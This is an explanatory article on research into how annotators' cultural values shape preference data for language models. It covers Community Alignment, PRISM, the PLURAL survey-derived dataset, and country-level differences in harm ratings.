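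The study also weakens some earlier evidence that personalization works on such data. Reported accuracy had been much higher for LoRe, an older method with a similar structure. But LoRe's published code formatted the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

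### Why the personal part added nothing

Annotators may differ only mildly, or choose so inconsistently that their differences are hard to see. Accuracy is insensitive to mild differences, because a preference about values changes the predicted choice only when the two responses are otherwise close. Suppose half the annotators mildly prefer traditional responses, with β = 0.5 in the earlier choice model, and half prefer secular ones equally mildly. Suppose also that everything else about two responses shifts the difference in their scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part would then predict about 67 percent of choices, as it did in Community Alignment.

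Under these assumptions, knowing for certain which half a person belongs to improves accuracy by only 2.4 points on pairs that lie one unit apart on the axis. If a fifth of all pairs are this far apart, the overall gain is about half a point. Estimating a person's half from a few dozen choices would achieve only part of that gain, and accuracy in the experiment varied by 0.19 points between runs. With β = 2, the gain would be about 26 points on the same pairs and 5 points overall, which would have been easy to detect. The null result is therefore evidence against strong and widespread differences on any axis that the embeddings represent well, but it does not rule out mild ones.

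The planted differences were too large to close this gap. In the PRISM test, the weaker of the two planted signals was half as long as the typical difference between two embeddings. If that typical difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would carry only 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times as strong as the signal along an ordinary direction. The invented personas' preferences were also unusually easy to infer, because the personas chose without error and the researchers left out pairs about which a persona was nearly indifferent. Even then, the method matched only about half of the personas to their own preferences rather than someone else's.

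Too little data per person is another plausible cause. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among the people who had contributed most, including 37 with at least 250 pairs. But 250 pairs are only about 83 choices, and by the earlier estimate a mild preference takes about 107 choices to detect, even if 60 percent of the candidate sets include both poles. The method also held out two-fifths of each person's data for tuning and testing. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person, so its null result is even weaker evidence about mild preferences.

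The restriction to English excluded about two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons. People who use a chatbot in Hindi or Portuguese may differ from each other in ways that people who use it in English do not. The language restriction probably isn't the main explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people found that preferences along the two Inglehart-Welzel axes varied widely within each country, including the United States.

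The embeddings may also miss the relevant differences. They come from a reward model trained to score general quality, and this training creates little pressure to encode whether good advice appeals to reason or to the authority of elders. Eldagla and colleagues computed directions for eleven named concepts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one concept at a time. The directions for "values" and "safety" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The embeddings may therefore also fail to separate secular from traditional values, although the texts that Claude wrote could also explain the similarity.

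The study did not test the secular versus traditional axis itself. None of its eleven concepts, which include helpfulness, fluency, formatting and creativity, corresponds to that axis. The researchers used the concepts to interpret the shared part, and they also used two of them, confidence and fluency, as directions for the preferences they planted in PRISM's embeddings. They interpreted personal parts only for the invented personas. Their conclusion is about whether personal weights of any kind improve predictions across all subjects, from travel tips to religion.

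Movva and colleagues trained larger reward models on Community Alignment without any information about the annotators and reached about 69 percent accuracy. The remaining 31 percent of choices could reflect individual taste, carelessness, or qualities of the responses that the models did not capture, so they don't establish whether the dataset reveals differences between people.

### Features on which annotators disagree

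Movva and colleagues looked for differences in specific features of the responses rather than in overall accuracy. They studied both the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express, meaning the features that predict their choices. In the English part of Community Alignment, several features concern tradition, authority or spirituality. For each, the table shows how much more often annotators chose a response with the feature, in percentage points and with length held constant, and how often the two responses in a pair differed on it.

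| Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority | +17 | 20% |
| Does not stress tradition, history or heritage | +6 | 13% |
| Recommends minimalist, budget-friendly traditional options | 0 | 14% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% |

The same method found no comparable feature in PRISM, where the nearest is a neutral discussion of religion, present in 6 percent of pairs. Community Alignment therefore offers people more choices relevant to the secular-traditional axis, but the table does not show which pole they prefer. Annotators favoured responses that were traditional and cautious, but also responses that did not dwell on tradition. Each feature also combines a value with something else. A person who rejects a spiritual reflection in answer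 to a practical question may want practical details, and one who picks the cautious option may like caution more than authority.

To find out whether annotators disagree, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate coefficient for each feature and assumed that these coefficients were normally distributed. For spiritual reflections, the average coefficient was −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between annotators. Given the assumed distribution, about 11 percent of annotators would prefer the spiritual response. Annotators differed most on whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, a feature unrelated to values. Its average coefficient was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, so an estimated 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

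These estimates are unlikely to be just noise. When the researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves and repeated the analysis on each, the two halves' rankings of features by divisiveness correlated at 0.77. The effect of spiritual reflections also varied with annotators' politics, and the effect of traditional, cautious advice varied with their country.

Movva and colleagues then used the preference for paragraphs or lists to personalize predictions. They fitted a general model on the half of the annotators who had contributed least, then estimated one personal coefficient for each remaining annotator from up to 16 conversations. This produced a small but statistically significant improvement of up to 1.1 percent in the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks likely choices above unlikely ones.

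Differences in method may explain why Movva and colleagues got this result when Reward Basis Decomposition got a null result. Movva and colleagues estimated a single coefficient per person, for a feature they already knew to be divisive, whereas the other method had to discover the directions itself and usually placed each person along several of them. The studies also used different measures of success and different samples. Together they suggest that individual differences in Community Alignment are real but small, and easier to detect when the relevant feature is known in advance. Neither study estimated a single coefficient per person for a preselected feature about values. Movva and colleagues chose formatting because they worried that personalizing political or value-laden features could create echo chambers.

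Their analysis also doesn't show how much Community Alignment's responses vary in other respects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to grade how far responses went along with users' claims. In 69.8 percent of Community Alignment's pairs, both responses received the same grade, compared with 39.6 percent in HH and 51.8 percent in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on responses that usually come from two different models. Asking one model for diverse values evidently did little to vary how readily it agreed with the user, so developers have to check coverage separately for every axis they care about.

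The same study shows how much measured preferences can depend on the setting. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. Community Alignment's annotators preferred it slightly less often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. An annotator's choices may therefore differ from what the same person would want from a chatbot at home.

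### Strength without direction

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compare datasets by how much the strength of preferences varies. Standard DPO has a fixed setting that determines how sharply the probability of choosing a response rises with its advantage over the alternative. A small advantage almost decides the choice when the setting is high, but leaves it nearly random when the setting is low. MixDPO replaces the single setting with a probability distribution and learns its shape during training. A wide distribution means that some choices look decisive and others nearly random.

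Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, on HH, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. The variance of the distribution fell quickly on HH and more slowly on the other two datasets, and it was generally highest on Community Alignment. They interpret this variance as a measure of how much the preferences in each dataset differ. The quick fall on HH fits its small group of annotators and narrower range of topics.

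But MixDPO does not use information about who made each choice, so a wide distribution does not necessarily reflect differences between people. It could arise because some people have firm preferences and others don't, but also because every annotator feels strongly about some prompts and not about others.

The setting is also always positive, so under the model everyone ranks responses in the same order and differs only in how decisive they are. When opposite preferences cancel out, as in the earlier example, MixDPO cannot distinguish the annotators from people who don't care about tradition. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction, but people with secular and traditional values differ in the direction of their preferences.

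The researchers took the idea from economists, who often avoid this restriction. In economists' mixed logit models of travel or shopping, each feature of an option has its own coefficient, which can follow a normal distribution and so be positive for some people and negative for others. Movva and colleagues' coefficients for individual annotators work in much the same way, so their approach is the better starting point for studying values.

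### Measuring the axis in Community Alignment

No published analysis appears to place Community Alignment's responses and choices on the Inglehart-Welzel axes. Zhang and colleagues used the axes for their survey and for the experiment with PRISM's prompts. The features that Movva and colleagues found only partly overlap with the secular versus traditional axis.

The dataset has what this analysis needs. After being checked against human labels in each language, a judge could place all four responses to each prompt on the axis. Researchers could then estimate β for every annotator, controlling for length, format and practical detail. To test whether the estimates reflect stable preferences, they could split each person's conversations in two and see whether people who lean traditional in one half also do so in the other. Prompts with ten or more annotators would allow a further check, because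 everyone who annotated the same prompt chose among the same responses.

This analysis could show how widely people differ on an axis even if most individual estimates were too noisy to use. The variance of the estimates across people is the true variance of β plus the square of the standard error. If the standard error is 0.32, the earlier figure for a person with 67 comparisons, and the true standard deviation of β between people is only 0.2, the estimates would have a variance of about 0.14, of which 0.10 is noise and 0.04 is real. With 3,603 annotators, the standard error of that variance is about 0.003, so researchers could easily tell that people differ. With 200 annotators, it is about 0.014, and the real variance would be less than three standard errors from zero.

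A stable difference between annotators might have a cause other than values. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of annotators, then compared its predictions for annotators inside and outside the training data. On Community Alignment, it did much worse on annotators outside the training data who had at most finished secondary school. These annotators did not differ from the others in their command of English or the subjects they discussed. But nearly all of them were recruited in a second wave, which Zhang and colleagues organized to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues see the recruitment as the most significant difference between them and the other annotators. Anyone who estimates β from these data should therefore compare people within the same wave before attributing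 a difference to their values.

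## Differences between countries, and preference data generated from surveys

The Inglehart-Welzel axes summarize national averages, so they may not describe how individual annotators differ, even when those annotators are recruited from both secular and traditional countries. A person's country still helps predict some judgements, such as whether they find a text offensive. Values surveys can also supply preference data more directly. One team has used language models to turn survey answers into about half a million synthetic preferences.

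### Averages and individuals

Suppose three people in each of three countries rate, from 1 to 10, how important God is to them and how much they respect authority. Higher numbers are more traditional. The table gives the rating for God first.

| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 6 | 7 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| B | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
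| C | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

The two averages rise together perfectly across the countries, so a factor analysis of the averages would find a single axis. Adding the two ratings gives everyone in A a score of 14, everyone in B a score of 8 and everyone in C a score of 4. This score separates the countries without error but cannot rank people within a country. The people in A still differ, since the first is more devout than deferential and the third is the reverse. Pooling all nine people gives a correlation of 0.73 between the ratings, which might lead someone to conclude that the axis describes individuals, although within each country one rating falls as the other rises.

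Averaging has a similar effect on real answers, though they are less tidy. Suppose a quarter of the variance in answers to each of two questions comes from the same differences between countries, and the rest is personal and unrelated between the questions. The two questions then correlate at only 0.25 among individuals. They correlate almost perfectly among national averages of 1,740 people, the usual sample size, because the personal part cancels out.

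If a developer estimates one β per country, where β measures how strongly people prefer traditional replies, all three people in country A get the same estimate. That estimate may be good enough for choosing a country's default, but it is a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

The formula for the axes uses the same loadings for every country, which Inglehart and Welzel estimated from national averages. In 2016, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the questions also fit together among individuals in each country. They used a form of factor analysis that fits the same axis in every country and checks whether the loadings agree. If the loadings differ, a one-point difference on a question may reflect different amounts of traditionalism in different countries. For example, "greater respect for authority"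 may bring to mind parents and teachers in one country and a dictator's police in another. Alemán and Woods concluded that individual scores were not comparable across most of the world, and that the questions worked as intended mainly in rich, established democracies.

Welzel and Inglehart replied that this was the wrong standard. They regard culture as a property of populations, so they judge a measure by whether a country's average predicts things outside the survey, such as how democratic the country is. They argued that the averages do so even where individuals' answers correlate only weakly with one another.

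In 2021, Welzel and other colleagues added that scales with fixed ends produce much of the mismatch arithmetically, however people understand the question. For example, the highest national average for the importance of God is 9.9 out of 10, so at least 85 percent of people in that country must have answered 10. When nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, their answers cannot correlate strongly with anything else, even if they understand the question as people elsewhere do.

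The reply is a persuasive defence of the map of countries, and Abels and colleagues also point out that independent studies have found similar axes. But the reply does not help with placing individual annotators, because it drops the requirement that the questions fit together among individuals. When 85 percent of people answer a question identically, for whatever reason, it cannot be used to rank those people. Researchers who want to know where annotators stand should therefore check that the questions work in each country where they recruit, or estimate β from the annotators' choices.

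### Country and judgements of harm

Much of the evidence on how annotators differ between countries comes from safety datasets, in which people judge whether a text, an image or a chatbot's reply is harmful. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight, including PRISM.

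The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone, one of the groups of countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as Latin America or Confucian. Where they could, they used a rater's country of birth or longest residence, since a recent migrant may not share the values of their new country. They then modelled the rating that person *i* gave to item *j* as

rating(i, j) = constant + demographics(i) + zone(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j).

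The term u is the person's general tendency to see harm, v is how harmful people in general find the item, and e is the remainder. Demographics are age, gender and, in most of the datasets, ethnicity. Adding the zone to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. One of the two exceptions, NLPositionality, had little chance of showing an effect because 97 percent of its raters belonged to a single zone.

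The zone had a real but small effect, and adding it reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.6 percent across the eight datasets. The reduction was 18.5 percent in CulturalFrames, where people judged whether images were stereotypical, and 1.1 percent in PRISM. Most of the variation in how readily people see harm is therefore between people of the same zone, age, gender and ethnicity.

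Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, also found both differences between groups and disagreement within them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts related to gender. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. But members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement about toxicity within the six groups compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. A few conservative or female raters therefore cannot represent all conservatives or all women.

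### Does the axis explain these differences?

A cultural zone reflects history, language and religion as well as a position on the map, so an effect of the zone may not be an effect of secular or traditional values. Saakyan and colleagues also replaced the zones with each country's scores on the two axes. In D3, a dataset of offensive texts with 4,309 raters in 21 countries, the traditional versus secular score improved the fit considerably, though less than the zones did. In PRISM, the zones predicted people's safety ratings, but the two axes did not, either separately or together. The raters in DICES-990 all live in the United States or India, so any measure that separates the two countries fits equally well.

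The mix of countries that raters come from makes it even harder to isolate the secular-traditional axis. Across all eight datasets combined, most raters come from countries that are secular and value self-expression, such as those of Protestant Europe, or from countries that are traditional and stress survival. Few come from countries that combine traditional with self-expression values, or secular with survival values. If the two larger groups disagree, an analyst cannot easily tell which axis is responsible. Recruiting raters from countries with the two rarer combinations would help more than adding raters from the others.

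All these analyses assign each rater their country's position on the two axes. Asking raters about their own values would be more direct. According to Saakyan and colleagues, earlier research found that individual moral values predict safety ratings better than demographics do, but collecting them is expensive. An annotator could answer the ten questions behind the two axes in only a few minutes.

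Abels and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They had language models answer survey questions in the role of particular people. Descriptions based on a person's own World Values Survey answers produced more accurate national averages than descriptions based on age, gender and education. Adding nationality improved accuracy a great deal for the demographic descriptions but only modestly for the value descriptions, so the value descriptions already contained much of the information that nationality provides. They warn that accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

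### Items that only one group considers harmful

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how much harmful content a narrow group of raters would miss. They divided the map into four quadrants, one for each combination of poles, and looked for items that a majority of raters in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. If H is the estimated probability that most people in a quadrant would call an item unsafe, the item's score for that quadrant is

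S = H × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃),

where H₁ to H₃ are the probabilities for the other quadrants, leaving out any with too few or too similar raters. An item is culturally sensitive if S exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant.

For example, one text in D3 called the Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The method first treats every possible share of objectors as equally likely, then updates on the votes. This gives H = 0.984 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so S is 0.98.

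By this definition, between 10.9 and 13.9 percent of the items were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with enough items for a good estimate. Three of these datasets had raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries, who were the only ones to object in 481 of 738 cases. A team that recruited only in Western Europe would have labelled most of these items safe.

Chance probably accounts for some of the 10 percent, because a quadrant needs only three raters to be counted. If two quadrants had three raters each, and every rater had the same 30 percent chance of calling an item unsafe, about 17 percent of items would qualify as sensitive even though the quadrants did not really differ. Larger groups or a stricter threshold would make such false positives rarer. At a threshold of 0.7, the share falls to about 2 percent in this example, and it fell to about 3 percent in the real datasets.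 The true figure may therefore be well below 10 percent, although the thin coverage of two quadrants could also have hidden some sensitive items.

Even a genuine disagreement does not settle what a model should do. Saakyan and colleagues warn that if a model always sides with the objecting group, the result could be censorship and needless refusals. For example, if one quadrant's objection were enough to rule out harsh criticism of the Church, users who want such criticism could not get it.

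### Why everyday prompts showed no such pattern

However, in Zhang and colleagues' survey on everyday prompts, preferences varied widely within each country, and the spread looked much the same in all five. Several explanations can reconcile this with the safety ratings.

The researchers point to the prompts, most of which had nothing to do with politics. People draw on their religious values when they judge an insult to the Church, but may not when they judge a request for productivity tips. The question was also different, as someone can find a text harmless and still not want it as a reply.

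None of the five countries is in the most secular or most traditional parts of the map, so Sweden, Japan and Jordan might have differed more.

Finally, small differences between countries are easy to miss when people within each country differ so much. If country accounts for 5 percent of the variance in a comparison of two equally large groups, the groups' averages are less than half a standard deviation apart and their distributions overlap by about 82 percent. A regression on thousands of ratings can detect such a difference, but the two distributions would look much alike on a plot. PRISM's result also suggests that people from different countries may want somewhat different things, but in ways that do not follow the two axes.

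### Who annotated Community Alignment

Community Alignment covers the same five countries as the survey, so its annotators also come from the middle of the secular versus traditional axis. Within those countries, Zhang and colleagues tried to match the people who use generative AI, not the whole population. They had trouble reaching older and less educated people. The table describes the full sample, including the second wave of recruitment.

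| Country | Annotators | Aged 55 or over | At most secondary school | Completed higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 7.8% | 16.6% | 74.1% |
| France | 505 | 7.7% | 6.5% | 77.4% |
| India | 1,192 | 4.2% | 14.9% | 81.7% |
| Italy | 531 | 8.9% | 15.8% | 74.5% |
| United States | 672 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 77.1% |

Even annotators who worked in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in English so the data-labelling company could check them. Zhang and colleagues think this requirement made less educated people harder to recruit outside the United States, and they caution that the data may not represent places where nobody speaks English. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

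These gaps matter for the secular versus traditional axis because older and less educated people tend to be more traditional in many countries. A researcher could give the underrepresented groups more weight, but India's sample has only about 50 people aged 55 or over. These people also speak some English and could use the annotation software, so they may differ from other Indians of their age. Zhang and colleagues identified a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it on education, and they advise against treating it as fully representative.

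### From survey answers to preferences

Values surveys reach many of the people whom annotation companies miss, because interviewers visit them at home, ask questions in widely spoken local languages and don't need them to use any software. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used such interviews to generate a preference dataset, released in July 2026. The interviews come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries.

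1. **Choosing questions.** The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped 18 groups about perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, or about personal faith and practice.
2. **Choosing people.** They picked 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. The countries come from every part of the Inglehart-Welzel map and include Sweden, Japan, Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan.
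3. **Writing scenarios.** For each person and question group, a language model received the person's answers and a demographic profile that included their country. It wrote five requests for advice that the person might send to a chatbot. For each request, it also wrote a short response that agreed with the person's answers and another that took a contrasting position.
4. **Expanding the responses.** A second prompt turned each short response into a full chatbot reply that argued for the same position.

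A triplet is a request with its two replies. Five triplets per person for each of 41 question groups would come to 410,000 for 2,000 people, but Agarwal and colleagues give the total as about 500,000. All the text is in English and comes from three models chosen at random: GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2.

In one triplet, a Brazilian woman in her fifties asks whether to join an unofficial strike at her factory, which has had two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises her to report the danger through official channels and protect her job. The other reply encourages her to stand with her coworkers. In another triplet, an elderly Indian farmer asks whether a drought is reason to give up rice, which his family has grown for generations. The preferred reply favours switching crops to protect the community's water.

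This procedure avoids the problem with ordinary sampling because every pair is designed to contain two opposed positions. But each person's recorded preference is inferred from their survey answers, not from a choice between the replies.

The selection of questions also limits what the dataset can show about the secular versus traditional axis. Agarwal and colleagues left out questions such as those on belief in God and attendance at religious services. The question most closely related to the axis, on the importance of God, was probably left out too. Other questions on the axis clearly fit their criterion for inclusion, such as whether children should learn obedience and whether abortion is justifiable. The dataset may therefore represent attitudes to family and authority better than the wish for a religious reply when grieving.

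### How much of the survey the dataset preserves

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between countries survived in the generated text by training a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. The classifier was right 89.4 percent of the time with the person's original survey answers and 78.0 percent of the time with the generated text, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. For the text, they turned each reply into a list of numbers, subtracted the numbers for the contrasting reply from those for the preferred one, and averaged the results for each person.

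A classifier can reach such high accuracy even when countries overlap heavily on any single axis, because it can add up many small differences, including ones unrelated to secular or traditional values. Suppose two countries' averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of 40 questions, and answers to different questions are unrelated within each country. A classifier could then identify a person's country 58 percent of the time from one question and 90 percent of the time from all 40.

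The 78 percent may also overstate how much of people's values the text preserves. The models that wrote the text were given each respondent's country, so they could have used assumptions about it as well as the respondent's answers. Subtracting one reply from the other removes place names and customs that appear in both, but not an assumption that affects only the preferred reply. A stricter test would withhold the country when generating the text and check whether the classifier could still recover it.

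To check differences within countries, the researchers compared how far apart respondents were in the survey and in the generated text. The two sets of distances had nearly the same distribution, so the text did not reduce each country to a few standard types. This does not show that the text preserved which respondents differ from each other, because the distribution would be the same if the models had shuffled views among respondents.

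### Training on PLURAL

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers that scored 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored its answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores across the nine dimensions.

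Training reduced this error by 15.7 percent (Japan) to 27.7 percent (India). Giving the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 percent. The survey answers themselves seem to have helped. With about 5,000 triplets for India, the error fell by 18.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent when the same pipeline used invented Indian personas instead of real respondents.

However, much of the improvement may have little to do with any particular country. On the seven-point scale, the error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943, but the five countries' own profiles are only 0.494 apart on average. Even after training, the Indian model was much farther from India's profile than these countries typically are from each other. This may be because managers filling in a questionnaire use the scale differently from a judge scoring a model's advice.

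The five trained models also ended up close together, at an average distance of 0.089. If the Indian model is about that far from the others, a model trained for another country would have an error of at most 1.03 on India's profile. That error would still be 21 percent lower than the original model's, even though the model was trained without any Indian data. The published results would be more convincing if they included each model's error on the other four countries.

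DPO kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries (0.089 out of 0.494). Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23 percent after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. The researchers conclude that the dataset contains more information about countries than a model learns through DPO. This fits the earlier finding that DPO narrows a model's range of replies more than supervised fine-tuning does. But a larger spread is useful only if each model moves toward its own country, which these percentages do not measure.

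Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on Community Alignment's choices for India and Brazil, the only countries in both evaluations, using only prompts that the annotators had written. This training moved the models moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, even though Community Alignment supplied about three times as many training pairs as PLURAL for India and nearly twice as many for Brazil.

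In a blind test, people from India, Brazil and Japan then compared replies from different models and picked the one more typical of their country's values. The table shows the estimated probability that they picked the PLURAL model's reply.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.57 |

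Neither result for Brazil differs significantly from 0.5, nor does the overall comparison with Community Alignment. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the differences would be smaller on typical dilemmas.

The comparison also favours PLURAL because its training data consists of dilemmas with opposed answers, much like the test, whereas Community Alignment's annotators chose the replies they liked best. If people in India and Brazil want similar replies to most requests, as the survey on everyday prompts suggests, even a model that learns their choices perfectly will not move toward a national profile, and this result would not indicate a flaw in the data.

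### Is the preferred reply really preferred?

The Integrated Values Survey asks people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might do so or never would. A model used one Brazilian woman's answers to write a story about a dangerous factory and labelled the advice she would prefer. However, someone who would never strike over pay might strike after two accidents in a month. The researchers read 50 triplets and judged 98 percent faithful to the questions and to the direction of the answers. This suggests that obvious errors are rare, but only the respondents could confirm that they would have chosen the replies labelled as preferred.

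The instructions also required the models to argue strongly for one side, so every preferred reply is one-sided and no pair includes a moderate reply. If the models produce better arguments for one pole than for the other, training will also conflate values with quality of argument. Models may not represent all groups equally well. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict each quadrant's safety judgements. On D3, the only dataset in the test with judgements from all four quadrants, no model consistently did better than labelling everything unsafe.

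A deeper objection is the one that led Zhang and colleagues to run their own survey: people's answers to a values survey may not predict which replies they prefer. How much this matters depends on the correlation between the two. If both follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, a person's survey position and their preference among replies fall on the same side of the average with probability

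1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the correlation *r* between people's survey answers and their choices of reply is 0.3, labels that researchers derive from the survey would be right for 60 percent of people. If *r* is 0.7, they would be right for 75 percent. Nobody appears to have measured *r* for the secular versus traditional axis. Researchers could do so by asking people the survey questions and then having them choose between PLURAL's replies without seeing the labels.

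The blind test came close to this. Its evaluators also said which reply matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not analyze these answers because they considered the sample too small to represent a population. The small sample was also part of why they asked about typical national values. The evaluators from India and Brazil were mostly men under 30, so their idea of what is typical may have been one-sided too.

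### Stereotypes and unequal treatment

A model that has learned a country's average can treat every user from that country as a typical citizen. If people in one country are on average half a standard deviation more traditional than people in another, about 31 percent of them are still more secular than the other country's average. A chatbot that gives traditional advice to everyone in the first country would serve these users badly. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony and unity, but that they personally valued individual expression more.

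Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of stereotyping but add that ignoring national tendencies also has a drawback, because everyone then gets the same, usually Western, default. PLURAL keeps each respondent's profile, so a developer could train on data from people with similar values in several countries instead of from everyone in one country. The experiments do not test this, since they always use the country's average as the target.

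Representing respondents' values faithfully can also mean arguing for discrimination. The survey asks whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and where a respondent agreed, PLURAL contains replies that defend this view. It also contains defences of bribery where a respondent considered bribery justifiable. The researchers deliberately kept these answers and left others to decide how to handle them. In their tests, training hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality, and they suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change.

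A dataset can record that many people hold a view without a chatbot having to recommend it. Researchers need the answers that favor unequal treatment to measure opinion accurately, but a developer can exclude them from training or limit when a model acts on them. Zhang and colleagues also say that they do not want models to follow every preference in a dataset. These limits matter most for people whom the majority view disadvantages. For example, a chatbot should not discourage a woman from applying for a promotion because most people in her country would.
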